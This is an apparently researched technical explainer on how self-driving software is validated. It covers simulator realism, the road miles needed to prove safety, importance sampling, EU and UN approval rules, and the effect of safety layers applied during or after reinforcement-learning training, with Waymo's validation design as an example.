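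Other failures come from situations that nobody thought to simulate. Gasgoo reports that Baidu's chief R&D architect gave the example of an arguing couple who suddenly lay down in a car's blind spot. Comparing scenes cannot reveal such an omission, because there is no simulated scene to compare. Engineers can only estimate how much they are missing, based on how often road driving still produces something new. A standard estimate, which I. J. Good developed from an idea by Alan Turing, divides the number of kinds of event seen exactly once by the total number of events. If test cars have logged 2,000 unusual events, and 60 kinds have occurred only once, about 3% of future unusual events will be of a kind not yet seen. The estimate does not measure how dangerous those events will be.

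### Measuring realism

The most direct test of a simulator is to run the same scenarios on a track and in simulation. Suppose a car fails 10 of 100 scenarios on the track and 10 of the same 100 in the simulator. The failure rates match, but the simulator is useful for finding dangerous situations only if the same scenarios fail in both. If eight scenarios fail in both, the correlation between the two sets of results is 0.78. If only one does, the correlation is zero, as expected by chance, and engineers who fix all the simulated failures will leave nine of the ten track failures unfixed.

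When simulation and road results disagree, engineers need to know which part of the simulator caused the difference. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) helps with this by comparing four set-ups: pure software, a physical vehicle in a virtual environment, a mixture of real and virtual surroundings, and fully real driving. If behaviour changes between two set-ups, this suggests that the cause is in the parts that differ. The study tested two driving systems and measured differences in movement, perception and driving behaviour. Its vehicle was a small-scale model driving indoors, and Lambertenghi and colleagues caution in a later review that reduced-scale physical tests do not by themselves establish how a full-size car will behave.

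Waabi, a company that develops self-driving lorries, applies paired tests to full-size vehicles. According to Transport Topics' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results*, the company records a real drive, copies one moment of it into the simulator with all the sensor data, lets the virtual lorry drive on from there and measures how far the two drives diverge. Waabi gives its simulator an average realism score of 99.7%. A high average can hide a poor match in the cases that matter most. The average would still be 99.7% if 99 scenes out of 100 matched perfectly and the only emergency scored 70%.

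Simulated traffic needs a different kind of score, because there is no single correct way for people to behave. A widely used one comes from Waymo's public competition. Each entry continues a recorded scene 32 times, and the score depends on how probable the recorded behaviour was among those continuations. If 8 of the 32 versions of a car are travelling at about the recorded speed at some moment, that speed gets a probability of roughly 0.25. The final score combines such probabilities for speed, distance to other road users and position on the road. But the scenes last only seconds and hardly ever contain a crash, so traffic can score well even if the simulated drivers never crash or crash ten times too often.

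*Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* addresses this weakness by comparing simulated and real crashes. At one roundabout, the simulated traffic had 1.25 crashes per 10,000 km, compared with 1.21 in reality, and the types and severity of the crashes were similar to those in police reports from 2016 to 2020. This is good evidence that simulated drivers can make mistakes about as often as people do. But it comes from only one roundabout, and engineers cannot repeat the check on a road where few crashes have occurred.

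Published tests of generative world models have not met the same standard. Nvidia compared OmniDreams with a reconstructed scene, which is itself a simulation. Baidu compared generated lidar data with real recordings, but this doesn't establish whether the car would drive the same way on a real street. A paired experiment is still missing, in which the same software drives the same scenarios on a track and in the generated world, with enough scenarios to include failures.

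### How many miles would prove a car safe

Developers could try to avoid the gap altogether by testing on real roads until the evidence is sufficient. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, worked out for the research organisation RAND how long that would take. If a car causes a death with probability *F* in each mile, the probability of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *F*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below *F*, the car has to drive so far that a car with exactly that rate would have had only a 5% chance of getting through without a death:

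*n* = ln(1 − 0.95) / ln(1 − *F*) ≈ 3/*F*

American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so *n* is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years. A death during the test does not prove that the car is worse than human drivers, but it lengthens the test:

| Deaths during the test | Miles needed | Time for 100 cars |
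|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| 1 | 435 million | 20 years |
| 2 | 578 million | 26 years |
| 3 | 711 million | 32 years |

Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that an estimate within 20% of the true value would require about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take the fleet 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. Less serious events require far less driving. Just under 4 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that the rate of reported injuries is below 77 per 100 million miles.

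The largest fleets are now approaching the first of these totals. Waymo has driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver. But the formula assumes that *F* stays the same throughout, as Lorenzo Strigini stresses in a discussion quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Waymo accumulated its miles in several cities, with changing software, and mostly after release, so they are stronger evidence about the service as a whole than about the next software version.

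### Why simulated miles do not count towards the total

A simulator could cover 275 million miles quickly, but those miles measure only the crash rate in the simulator. Suppose a car's cameras fail to detect people in one kind of low sunlight, causing a death every 50 million miles, and the simulator does not reproduce this glare. The car could drive 10 billion simulated miles without a death, while its real rate would be at least 2 deaths per 100 million miles, almost twice the human rate. More simulated driving would only make the engineers more certain of the wrong rate. They would need to know how often the car fails for reasons missing from the simulator, and showing that this rate is low enough would again take hundreds of millions of real miles.

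Simulated tests can still make real ones more informative if engineers run some scenarios both ways. *Sim2Val* (2025) uses a statistical method called control variates:

estimated real failure rate = *R* + *β* × (*S*<sub>all</sub> − *S*<sub>paired</sub>)

Here *R* is the failure rate in the real tests, *S*<sub>paired</sub> is the rate in simulated versions of the same tests, and *S*<sub>all</sub> is the rate in a much larger set of simulated tests. *β* reflects how closely real and simulated results are correlated. In the example with eight shared failures, *R* and *S*<sub>paired</sub> are both 10% and *β* is 0.78. If 7% of a very large simulated set fails, the 100 paired scenarios were harder than average, and the estimate falls from 10% to about 7.7%.

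With unlimited simulation, the variance of the estimate shrinks to (1 − *ρ*²) times its original value, where *ρ* is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.78, 100 real tests become as informative as about 250 without simulation. At 0.3, they are as informative as about 110, and at zero the simulation adds nothing. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) applies a related method, prediction-powered inference, to robots. This method also requires a small number of paired tests, and it gives valid confidence intervals even when the simulator is biased.

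These methods work for failures common enough to appear in the paired tests, but a developer would have no real fatal crashes from which to calculate the correlation.

### Importance sampling

Rare events are a problem in simulation too. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* describes the usual way to estimate a crash rate, which is to run tests in realistic traffic and divide the number of crashes by the number of tests. If crashes are very rare, nearly all the computing goes into simulating uneventful driving.

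Importance sampling makes dangerous events more frequent in simulation, then weights the results to correct for the change. Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously during one merge in 100,000 in real traffic, and the tested car crashes in 5% of those cases. The crash rate is then 5 in 10 million merges, and ordinary simulation would need about 100 million merges to produce 50 crashes. If engineers make the dangerous cut-in happen in one merge out of ten, 10,000 merges are enough to produce 50 crashes. Each crash gets a weight equal to its natural probability divided by its probability in the test, here 0.00001/0.1 = 0.0001. The estimate is 50 × 0.0001 / 10,000, which is again 5 in 10 million.

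In real traffic, danger arises from long sequences of movements by several vehicles, and testers have to choose which sequences to make more frequent. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to choose. The surrounding vehicles normally drive as people do in recorded traffic, but at selected moments the network makes one of them attempt a dangerous manoeuvre with a certain probability. The network is rewarded for reducing the variance of the crash estimate. Most moments contain no danger, so Feng and colleagues removed them from the training data, which meant discarding 99.8% of all time steps on a two-lane motorway.

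In ordinary simulation, estimating the crash rate to within 30% with 90% confidence requires about 30 crashes. On 400 metres of motorway, the tested software crashed 1.58 times per 10 million runs, so 30 crashes take about 190 million runs. In the adversarial traffic it crashed about 20,000 times as often, and 91,000 runs gave the same precision.

| Test | Ordinary method | With the trained traffic |
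|---|---|---|
| 400 m of two-lane motorway, simulated | 190 million tests | 91,000 |
| 25 km of three-lane motorway, simulated | 1.7 million | 1,800 |
| German roundabout, simulated | 8.9 million | 3,760 |
| Real car on a motorway track | 25 million | 156 |
| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 |

For the last two rows, a Lincoln MKZ running open-source driving software drove on test tracks in Michigan and reacted to vehicles that existed only in a simulator. This removes most of the error from simulating vehicle dynamics, since the car and the road surface were real.

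Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that on average they equal the result of ordinary testing in the simulated traffic. How closely they match the crash rate on a real road depends on the traffic model. If dangerous cut-ins are three times as common as the model assumes, the true rate of crashes from cut-ins is three times the estimate, however many tests the engineers run. The estimates also omit crashes from any event to which the model gives zero probability. The study varied only road layout and the movements of other vehicles, so its estimates don't account for weather.

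Later work tries to rely less on a traffic model. *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* (Qian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) starts from 15-second recordings of American drivers, 55,920 of normal driving and 90 of crashes. Its method selects 118 of these cases, spread widely enough to include unusual ones, and weights them so that together they resemble the whole collection. A car's results on the 118 cases yield a risk relative to human drivers, where 2.5 means the car is 2.5 times as likely to crash. The researchers excluded crashes that involved only one vehicle, so the test would not reveal a car that tends to leave the road on an empty bend. Testers also have to rebuild every case on a track or in a simulator, which reintroduces a gap between the test and real driving.

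*Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) presents a method for finding failures, which does not require an exact crash rate. Because tests on the real system take more resources, the method first runs many tests on a stand-in, such as a simulator, and uses the results to choose the few real tests most likely to fail.

### What regulators require of simulation evidence

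In the European Union, an authority has to approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) applies to fully automated vehicles that operate in a fixed area, drive a fixed route or park themselves. A manufacturer may use simulation as evidence if it shows that the simulator is credible. Credibility covers what the simulator can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the vehicle and its operating conditions.

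The manufacturer has to describe the whole chain of simulation tools, justify the assumptions behind it and check the code for numerical errors. It then varies the inputs to find out which affect the results most. Next, it validates the simulation by comparing simulated and real measurements, such as detection rates, speeds or the moment at which the car begins to brake. Finally, it calculates how the uncertainty in every input affects the result and adds a safety margin where necessary. For example, if the simulated car stops 2 metres before a pedestrian, the result supports the claim that the car stops in time when the uncertainty is 1.5 metres, but not when it is 2.5 metres.

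All this goes into a "simulation handbook", which the authority assesses. The authority may also run its own physical tests, and the regulation requires track tests in any case. For instance, a car that changes lanes must handle a motorcycle approaching from behind and another vehicle moving into the same space. After release, the manufacturer must show every year that the car's road performance is consistent with the pre-release assessment, which also serves as a check on the simulator.

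The regulation sets no numerical limit for the difference between simulation and reality, so the manufacturer proposes a tolerance and justifies it. This is sensible because parking and motorway merging need different simulator accuracy, but it relies heavily on the authority's competence. Another clause requires enough validation scenarios to ensure that the simulator performs equally well outside them. It is hard to see how anyone could demonstrate this for rare events. In March 2026 the Commission amended the regulation. The amendment removes the limit on the number of approved vehicles for automated valet parking, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026), so the validation evidence will now have to support mass production.

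The United Nations has prepared similar rules for a larger group of countries. Its forum for vehicle regulations approved UN Regulation No. 185 on automated driving systems in June 2026. Manufacturers will need an audited safety management system, and UN News (2026) reports that their virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria. The regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the participating countries on 30 July, and the text will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object by the end of January 2027.

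Regulators have not yet agreed how far simulation may replace physical tests in vehicle rules generally. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows vehicle regulation, lists credibility levels, safety margins and the qualifications of the authorities among the issues still open in UN talks on this question.

The United States does not require government approval before a vehicle is sold. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and the federal regulator can order a recall if a defect appears later. A developer therefore does not have to submit a credibility assessment of its simulator to the federal government before release, although states such as California require permits. Regulation No. 185 will not apply there, because it belongs to a 1958 agreement that the United States never joined. A parallel UN text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, falls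 under a 1998 agreement that the country did join, but it would bind American manufacturers only if the government adopted it as a national rule. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the draft combines simulation with track and road tests and requires an assessment of the manufacturer's safety argument instead of setting explicit performance figures.

### How much weight simulation can bear

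The best argument for relying heavily on simulation is that a feasible road test can prove little. According to Gasgoo, Baidu drives each new version of its software more than 700,000 km (about 435,000 miles) with a safety operator, and releases it only if no dangerous situation occurs. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, driving that far without a crash shows with 95% confidence only that the crash rate is below 690 per 100 million miles. American drivers have about 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The absence of near misses strengthens the evidence somewhat, but even this very expensive test cannot show that a new version crashes less often than human drivers, let alone that it causes fewer deaths.

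Simulation also allows comparisons that are impossible on a public road, where nobody can repeat a situation exactly. *Fail2Drive*, a benchmark in the CARLA simulator, pairs each unfamiliar situation with a familiar one at the same place and with the same traffic, so any difference in the result comes from the one change.

However, simulated results do not always hold on the road. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite experiments in which failures found in simulation occurred only partly on the corresponding physical vehicle, and others in which different simulators gave different results for the same driver-assistance system. *Fail2Drive* (2026) does not claim that its results transfer directly to real roads. A more fundamental problem is that developers rely on simulation most for rare and dangerous events, for which they have the fewest real recordings to check it against. A simulator validated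 on thousands of ordinary lane changes may still be wrong about a lane change in which a motorcyclist falls.

This objection applies much more to absolute crash rates than to comparisons between software versions. If a simulator understates the crash rates of two versions by the same factor, it still ranks them correctly. A failure it reveals is also worth investigating, even if nobody knows how often it would occur. The ranking becomes unreliable when one version has learned to exploit the simulator's errors, as the cars in Tartu did on sharp bends. Developers can reduce that risk by checking the policy in a second simulator and by repeating on a track the scenarios where the new version appears to have improved most.

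## Applying the safety restriction during training, after it, or both

Developers who train a policy entirely in simulation, where crashes are harmless, could leave the safety layer off until the car drives on a road. The policy would then learn from its crashes, and the computers would not have to check every action during training. Keeping the layer on in simulation would instead let the policy practise under the same restrictions it will have on the road. Developers could also use the layer only in training and then remove it to save computing time in the vehicle, if the policy has learned to be safe on its own.

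### Four combinations on German motorways

Krasowski and colleagues compared all these options in a 2020 lane-change study. They used 5.1 hours of traffic recorded at six places on German motorways with two or three lanes. In each recorded scene, they replaced one car with the learning agent. The agent had to reach the spot where the real car had been at the end of the scene, about 12.5 seconds later. It could change lane to the left, change lane to the right, or continue as before. The safety layer masked every manoeuvre that it could not verify as safe by set-based prediction.

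The agent received a reward of 100 for reaching the goal, a penalty of 100 for a collision, and a further penalty for driving too close to another vehicle. The researchers trained two kinds of neural network, one of which had a memory of earlier moments, and trained each kind with and without the layer. They then tested the four agents on the 20% of scenes they had kept out of training.

| Layer in training | Layer in testing | Scenes with a collision | Scenes in which the agent reached its goal |
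|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 0.8–1.3% | 95–97% |
| On | On | 0% | 75–88% |
| On | Off | 23–27% | 25% and 62% lower than for agents trained without the layer |
| Off | On | 0% | 87% |

The scenes are short, so a collision in 0.8–1.3% of them means one crash every 16 to 26 minutes. The agents that trained with the layer and then drove without it crashed about once every 50 seconds.

With the safety layer on during the test, how the agents had trained made no difference to whether they collided and little difference to their progress. Both agents trained without the restriction reached the goal in 87% of scenes, as did the agent trained with the restriction and a memory. The agent trained with the restriction but without a memory reached it in 75%. Most of the lost progress therefore comes from the layer's caution during the test, which leaves the car little room in dense traffic.

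The choice of goals may account for some of the loss. Each goal was a place that a human driver had reached in the same time, and the human drivers sometimes kept less than the safe distance. The restricted agents always kept the safe distance, although their average speeds were almost the same as the human drivers'.

The other cars replayed recorded trajectories and did not react to the agent, so some ran into the back of its car. Krasowski and colleagues excluded scenes with collisions that the agent had not caused. The zeros in the table therefore show that the restricted agents caused no collisions, which is what legal safety requires, but they do not measure how often other drivers would have hit the agents' cars.

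### Why the agents came to depend on the layer

According to Krasowski and colleagues, the agents crashed after the restriction was removed because they had not learned to handle dangerous situations. While restricted, they had never been in one or received the large penalties that follow.

Suppose the car is behind the lorry and its goal is in the left lane. The mask removes the option of pulling out whenever the gap on the left is too small. When the gap is large enough, pulling out brings the car closer to its goal and earns a reward. The network therefore learns that pulling out is good and never receives an example of it going wrong. If the mask is removed after training, the network pulls out even when a car in the left lane is ten metres behind.

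Wang (2022), in *Ensuring Safety of Learning-Based Motion Planners Using Control Barrier Functions*, found the same dependence in a policy that controlled steering and acceleration directly, with a safety layer that corrected its actions by projection. Wang also trained an agent that lost reward in proportion to the size of each correction. The tests used 40-second recorded motorway scenes and a second set of scenes in SUMO, a traffic simulator in which the other vehicles react.

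| Training | Layer in testing | Recorded traffic: collisions | Recorded traffic: goal reached | Reactive traffic: collisions | Reactive traffic: goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without layer | Off | 3.1% | 83% | 0.9% | 88% |
| With layer | On | 0% | 93% | 0% | 69% |
| With layer | Off | 29.3% | 48% | 4.5% | 35% |
| With layer and penalty | On | 0% | 88% | 0% | 82% |
| With layer and penalty | Off | 4.3% | 90% | 0.8% | 82% |

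The agent trained with the layer but without the penalty also left the road when the layer was off, in 19% of recorded scenes and 34% of reactive ones. Adding the penalty brought both figures below 0.5%. The penalty therefore removed most of the agent's dependence on the layer, and the resulting policy was about as safe on its own as one trained without the restriction.

When other vehicles could react, the restricted agent reached its goal in only 69% of scenes, against 88% for the unrestricted agent. Tests in recorded traffic did not show this loss, as the restricted agent reached its goal more often there than the unrestricted one. The penalty recovered most of the loss, presumably because an agent that plans around the safety layer wastes less time on manoeuvres that the layer will stop.

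### What the penalty does and what the layer does

Wang's experiment always combined the penalty with the layer, so it cannot show which of them taught the agent to be safe. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) separated the two in a simpler task where a simulated robot crossed a flat area with obstacles. They tested each policy in 1,000 random layouts.

| Training | Success with the layer on | Success with the layer off |
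|---|---|---|
| Layer and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Layer only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

Once the layer was removed, a robot trained with the layer alone did worse than one that had never had a layer, which agrees with the two motorway experiments. The penalty alone did almost as well as the combination, so nearly all the safety that remained after removal came from the penalty. The combination had a clearer advantage when the researchers added random disturbances to the robot's motion (91.7% against 87.6%). It also prevented collisions during training, which the penalty alone did not.

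Yang and colleagues then ran a humanoid robot without the layer, and it avoided obstacles and climbed stairs. They argue that noisy sensors and limited computing make a layer hard to use on such a machine. For a car, the same numbers are a reason to keep the layer, since removing it raised the failure rate from 1% to 7.3% even for the best policy.

Engineers cannot use this penalty directly with masking, because the policy never proposes a rejected action and so there is no correction to measure. One substitute is to add invented experiences to the training data. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Shielding for Autonomous Vehicles*, Zoon (2021) did this in the CARLA simulator so that the agent would stop proposing actions its shield would overrule. Zoon also tried changing the quantity the learner minimises. Both methods worked, but the tests covered only driving along a straight road, with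 and without other vehicles.

### A car-following study that points the other way

In one driving experiment, the policy stayed safe after the researchers removed the safety layer. Kuutti, Bowden and Fallah (2021), in *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages*, trained an agent to follow another car at a headway of two seconds, where headway is the gap divided by the follower's speed. The layer consisted of two braking rules, called "safety cages". One applies when the headway falls to 1.6 seconds or less, and the other when the cars would collide within 2.5 seconds at their present speeds. At a headway of 1.3 seconds, for example, the car must brake with at least 35% of full force.

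The agent trained without cages crashed 30 times during training, and the agent trained with them never did. Kuutti and colleagues then let both agents drive without cages for ten hours in a detailed simulator, and neither crashed. The agent trained with cages had a slightly longer minimum headway (1.69 seconds, against 1.53 for the other) but a smaller minimum distance (13.4 metres, against 15.3).

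The difference was much larger for a deliberately undersized network. It crashed in all 120 test runs when trained without cages and in none when trained with them, although in the latter case its headway once fell to 0.79 seconds. The cages had kept the small network in situations it could learn from.

This result does not contradict the motorway experiments, for two reasons. The agent lost 0.1 of its reward whenever it breached a cage, so its training included the kind of penalty that worked for Wang. The task also rewarded safe behaviour, since a car that keeps a two-second headway stays clear of both cages. In a lane change, however, the reward encourages the car to move into a gap that may be too small, so the policy has to learn safety separately from the task.

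### Adding the layer only after training

If a safety layer is added only after training, it will prevent collisions, but the policy will have had no practice driving with it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this approach as simple, with the drawback that the policy "may never internalize safety".

Interventions then tend to replace collisions with failures to finish the task. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of CAV Platoon Joining Maneuvers in Mixed Traffic* (2026) tested policies that steer a car into a platoon, a closely spaced group of connected vehicles. Some policies often led to collisions in heavy traffic. The researchers added a check that allowed a lane change only if the car was at least two seconds from a collision. Collisions fell almost to zero, but the car abandoned the manoeuvre more often.

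A policy may also keep proposing the same forbidden action while the layer keeps stopping it, which makes the vehicle jerk back and forth, a problem control engineers call chattering. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) measured its effect on a simulated drone flying a figure of eight, with a maximum score of 250. A controller trained without the layer scored 222 on its own and 200 with the layer. A controller trained with the layer and a penalty for corrections scored 214 with the layer and 31 without it. With the layer, its commands also changed less than half as abruptly as the first controller's.

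A penalty ten times as large removed this dependence almost entirely. The score was then 211 with or without the layer, although the drone still sometimes broke its limits when the layer was off.

Training with the layer has a smaller advantage when the unrestricted learner is penalised for breaking the limits. When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues used a well-chosen penalty, the unrestricted learner scored 210 with the layer added afterwards, only 2% less than the 214 from training with the layer. On a real drone, plain unrestricted training scored 264, unrestricted training with a penalty scored 312, and training with the layer scored 316. Together with the 87% in the motorway study, this suggests that a policy from unrestricted training usually performs well when a layer is added later, if its rewards already discourage danger.

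### Why the gap could grow on longer drives

Motorway scenes of 12.5 seconds may be too short to reveal the problem with adding the safety layer only after training. Geiger and Straehle (2022), in *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning*, analysed this problem mathematically for policies that learn by imitating human drivers. The difference in total cost between the imitator and the human grows at most in proportion to the length of the drive if the layer is present in both training and use, but it can grow with the square of the length if engineers add the layer only for use.

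In their example, a human driver always keeps a constant distance from the car ahead. The imitator occasionally drifts too close, but it learned in training how to restore the distance. When engineers add the safety layer after training, it blocks that recovery and forces the car onto the hard shoulder. The imitator has no experience of leaving the hard shoulder, so it stays there for the rest of the drive.

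If the chance of such an error is *ε* at each decision and the drive has *T* decisions, the car is stuck for about *εT*²/2 decisions on average, as long as *εT* is small. With *ε* = 1 in 10,000 and ten decisions a second, that is half a decision in a ten-second drive and eight decisions in a 40-second drive, so a drive four times as long has 16 times the loss. The growth slows on very long drives because the car cannot be stuck for longer than the whole drive.

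The square is a worst case, and Geiger and Straehle prove only that some environments reach it. They also assume that the human driver is always safe and that the layer never changes an action the human would take. In their own test on German motorway recordings, the position error over four seconds was at most about 3% smaller when the layer was present in training than when it was added only afterwards. Neither version crashed, whereas imitators with no layer followed the human drivers more closely but crashed or left the road in 11–13% of runs with the standard method. The effect measured so far is small, but the theory gives a reason to test long drives.

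### When restriction costs no performance

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under ideal conditions, a safety layer used in training need not limit how good the policy can become. If the layer blocks only actions that would make safety impossible to guarantee, and the same layer stays on after training, the learner can eventually do as well as the best policy that never breaks the safety rules. The learner does not need to know about the layer for this to hold.

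In tests with a simulated wheeled robot, a safety layer that verified the robot had a way to stop allowed no violations in any of five runs per task. The restricted learner's final scores matched or exceeded those of the unrestricted learner. On one task, which rewarded speed near a wall, the restricted learner also learned faster because it spent no time on attempts that ended in the wall.

A layer for road traffic does not meet the ideal condition, because its check also rejects some safe actions. The theorem therefore helps to identify the source of lost progress. Once training is long enough, the loss comes from these unnecessary rejections, and engineers can reduce it by tightening the prediction.

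Newer work on robots relies on the same principle. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) says that using the same filter in training and deployment is critical, because the policy then learns to avoid interventions. *FAITH* (2026) trains the policy through a learned filter and includes no safety term in the reward. But a learned filter only approximates the ideal one, so the theoretical guarantee does not extend to the finished controller.

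### The price in computing time

In the motorway study, the restricted agents converged after one million training steps and the unrestricted ones after three million. However, the average step took about 49 times as long with the layer (5.46 seconds, compared with 0.112 seconds without it), because the layer had to check every possible path. Krasowski and colleagues report that computing time increased 16 times, but do not explain the figure. It may refer to the whole of training, which would take about 16 times as long because the restricted agents needed only a third of the steps.

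On a single processor, a million of the slow steps would take 63 days, and three million of the fast ones would take just under four days. Krasowski and colleagues say they would need to optimise their program before real vehicles could benefit from the faster learning.

Restriction saves training time only if it reduces the number of steps by a larger factor than it lengthens each step. For the simulated drone, each step took five times as long, but the learner needed only 40% as many steps to reach a score of 200, so training took about twice as long. A second simulator, which also ran the drone's internal software, was slower even without restriction, and restriction added only 14% to the time per step. If the saving in steps were the same there, training would take less than half as long with restriction as without it.

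Safety checks therefore slow training most in the fast abstract simulators that developers use for self-play. Checks that take 10 milliseconds each would need 13,000 ordinary processors, each running one check at a time, to keep up with TerraZero's 1.3 million agent steps a second. Simple safety layers avoid this problem. Yang and colleagues replaced the optimisation in theirs with a single formula and could apply it in 4,096 simulated worlds at once.

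### Which setting to use at each stage

For training that takes place only in simulation, the evidence favours starting without the layer, with penalties for collisions and for driving too close. Engineers can then switch the layer on and measure how much progress the policy loses and how often the layer intervenes, both in short scenes and on drives of many minutes. If the loss is small, as it was in the drone study with a good penalty, no further training is needed. If the car gets stuck or chatters, they can continue training with the layer on and a penalty for each correction. None of these experiments tested that order of training, so measuring the layer's effect matters more than following the order. Restricting the learner from the start makes sense when the check takes little computation, the simulator is slow, or the network fails to learn without help, as Kuutti's small network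 did.

Fine-tuning on a real vehicle requires the layer from the start, because exploratory errors have physical consequences. In the drone simulation, unrestricted learners broke the limits in 67–83% of training steps, and restricted ones in about 0.2%. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) describes learning to handle junctions on an automated vehicle under this kind of restriction, using predictions to limit what the learner may try. The policy should practise with the layer in simulation beforehand, since otherwise it would keep triggering interventions during its first hours on the road. The penalty for corrections should also stay on, so that the policy does not learn to depend on the layer.

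A released car should always have the safety layer on, however its policy was trained. Motorway agents trained without the restriction still crashed once every 16 to 26 minutes, and no experiment here produced a policy that drove safely enough on its own to justify removing the layer.

The policy should nevertheless be as safe as possible without the layer, because the layer can fail unnoticed, for example when the sensors miss a motorcycle. Suppose the layer fails this way in 1% of scenes, and these scenes are no harder than others. At the collision rates Wang measured in recorded traffic, the agent trained without a penalty would crash in about 0.29% of all scenes, and the agent trained with one in about 0.04%. Layers that rely on forecasts leave even more collisions for the policy to avoid. In *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026),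 such a layer reduced collisions in simulated merging from 14.8% of runs, but they still occurred in 1.9%.

Before release, engineers should test each version with the safety layer switched off, but only in simulation. A sharp rise in collisions means the policy depends on the layer, and more training with a penalty for the layer's corrections can reduce that dependence. Engineers should repeat the test with the layer on whenever they change its braking assumptions or predictions, because the policy has learned to drive with the old ones.

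## How developers use both methods before and after road release

Waymo's driverless taxis use both methods. The policy learns in simulation, and a separate program on board checks each trajectory before the car follows it. A new version of the software must also pass an internal review before it carries passengers. Waymo's engineers might, for example, change how the software predicts other road users' intentions, so that a car stuck behind a lorry pulls out into gaps it used to pass up.

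### Training and scoring the new version

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, a company post from December 2025, describes an "inner learning loop". The policy drives in the simulator, a program called the Critic evaluates the driving, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy. The Critic checks for illegal and dangerous driving, rough turns and uncomfortable braking. It could therefore give a low score to a lane change that forces the driver behind to brake hard, even if nobody crashes. The policy gets such scores far more often than crash penalties.

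The policy, the simulator and the Critic each exist as a large "teacher" model and a smaller "student" that imitates it. The teachers are too big to run in a car or to simulate hundreds of millions of miles. Engineers have to test the student policy itself because it drives the car and may have lost some of the teacher's skill.

All three also build on one network, the Waymo Foundation Model. This saves work, but it could lead them to make the same mistakes. If the network misclassified a school bus's flashing red lights as brake lights, the policy might drive on and the Critic might fail to flag the error. Waymo acknowledges in its August 2026 post that without a good Critic, the driving software risks "grading its own homework". The company also uses complaints from passengers and residents, which are a more independent way to find errors.

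### What the validation layer checks

The new version will still propose some bad trajectories. According to the August post, a separate AI-based system checks every proposal against traffic laws and hard limits based on physics, and acts as a "hard backstop" if a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision.

Waymo's layer has the same position in the car as the formal safety layers, but the public evidence for it is much weaker. Neither of Waymo's posts contains a proof, a list of the limits or a figure for how often the layer rejects a trajectory. They also leave out what the car does after a rejection, including whether it has a fail-safe manoeuvre ready.

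A hard limit is only as reliable as the estimates compared with it. Suppose the car pulls out at 22 m/s, 15 metres in front of a car travelling at 30 m/s. If neither changes speed, they collide in just under two seconds. A layer that uses a learned prediction may accept the manoeuvre because the driver behind will probably brake, but a check based on safe distances rejects it because the gap is safe only if that driver reacts in time. The posts do not specify which method Waymo's layer uses.

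It is also unclear how independent the layer is. Waymo calls it independent, but the December post says the part of the network that generates trajectories also produces signals for validating them. An error in that part could affect both a trajectory and its validation.

Publishing the intervention rate would help outsiders judge the design. A rise after a software change could mean the policy had come to depend on the layer, as the agents in the motorway experiments did.

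### Other developers and the case against a separate checker

Mobileye has published the most about its rules. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues described a design in which learning sets the goals and a conventional planner applies fixed constraints. The company later developed RSS to supply those constraints. Anyone can recalculate an RSS distance, but judging a particular car also requires knowing the braking and response values it uses.

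Nvidia's design for carmakers runs a learned driving model alongside a conventional driving program, and another component chooses between them. For simulation, Nvidia has a real-time world model called OmniDreams. Baidu has described its simulator, Apollo World, in detail, but it treats the driving software mainly as something to test, so the description is little help in comparing how onboard systems restrict a car's actions.

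Wayve and Tesla rely more on end-to-end networks, which turn sensor data directly into a driving plan or commands. Both also use learned world models to generate scenes for testing. Tesla is trying to develop a driver-assistance system into a fully autonomous one. Waymo has called that route a "false summit", which Electrek interprets as criticism of Tesla in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*. As long as a car has a human supervisor, that person is the check on its driving, with the weaknesses that the Tempe crash exposed.

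There are good arguments for leaving out a separate checker. A checker usually works from a list of objects, positions and lanes, which omits details such as a pedestrian's glance over the shoulder. A network that receives images can learn to use those details. Waymo itself argues for fewer and larger models, so that data rather than "brittle human priors" determines what matters.

A checker can also cause danger by blocking safe manoeuvres. If it wrongly rejects one trajectory in a million and the car makes ten decisions a second, the checker intervenes unnecessarily about once every 28 hours of driving. Some of those interventions could be hard braking in front of another vehicle. If the sensors miss a motorcycle, a checker that uses the same sensor data misses it too.

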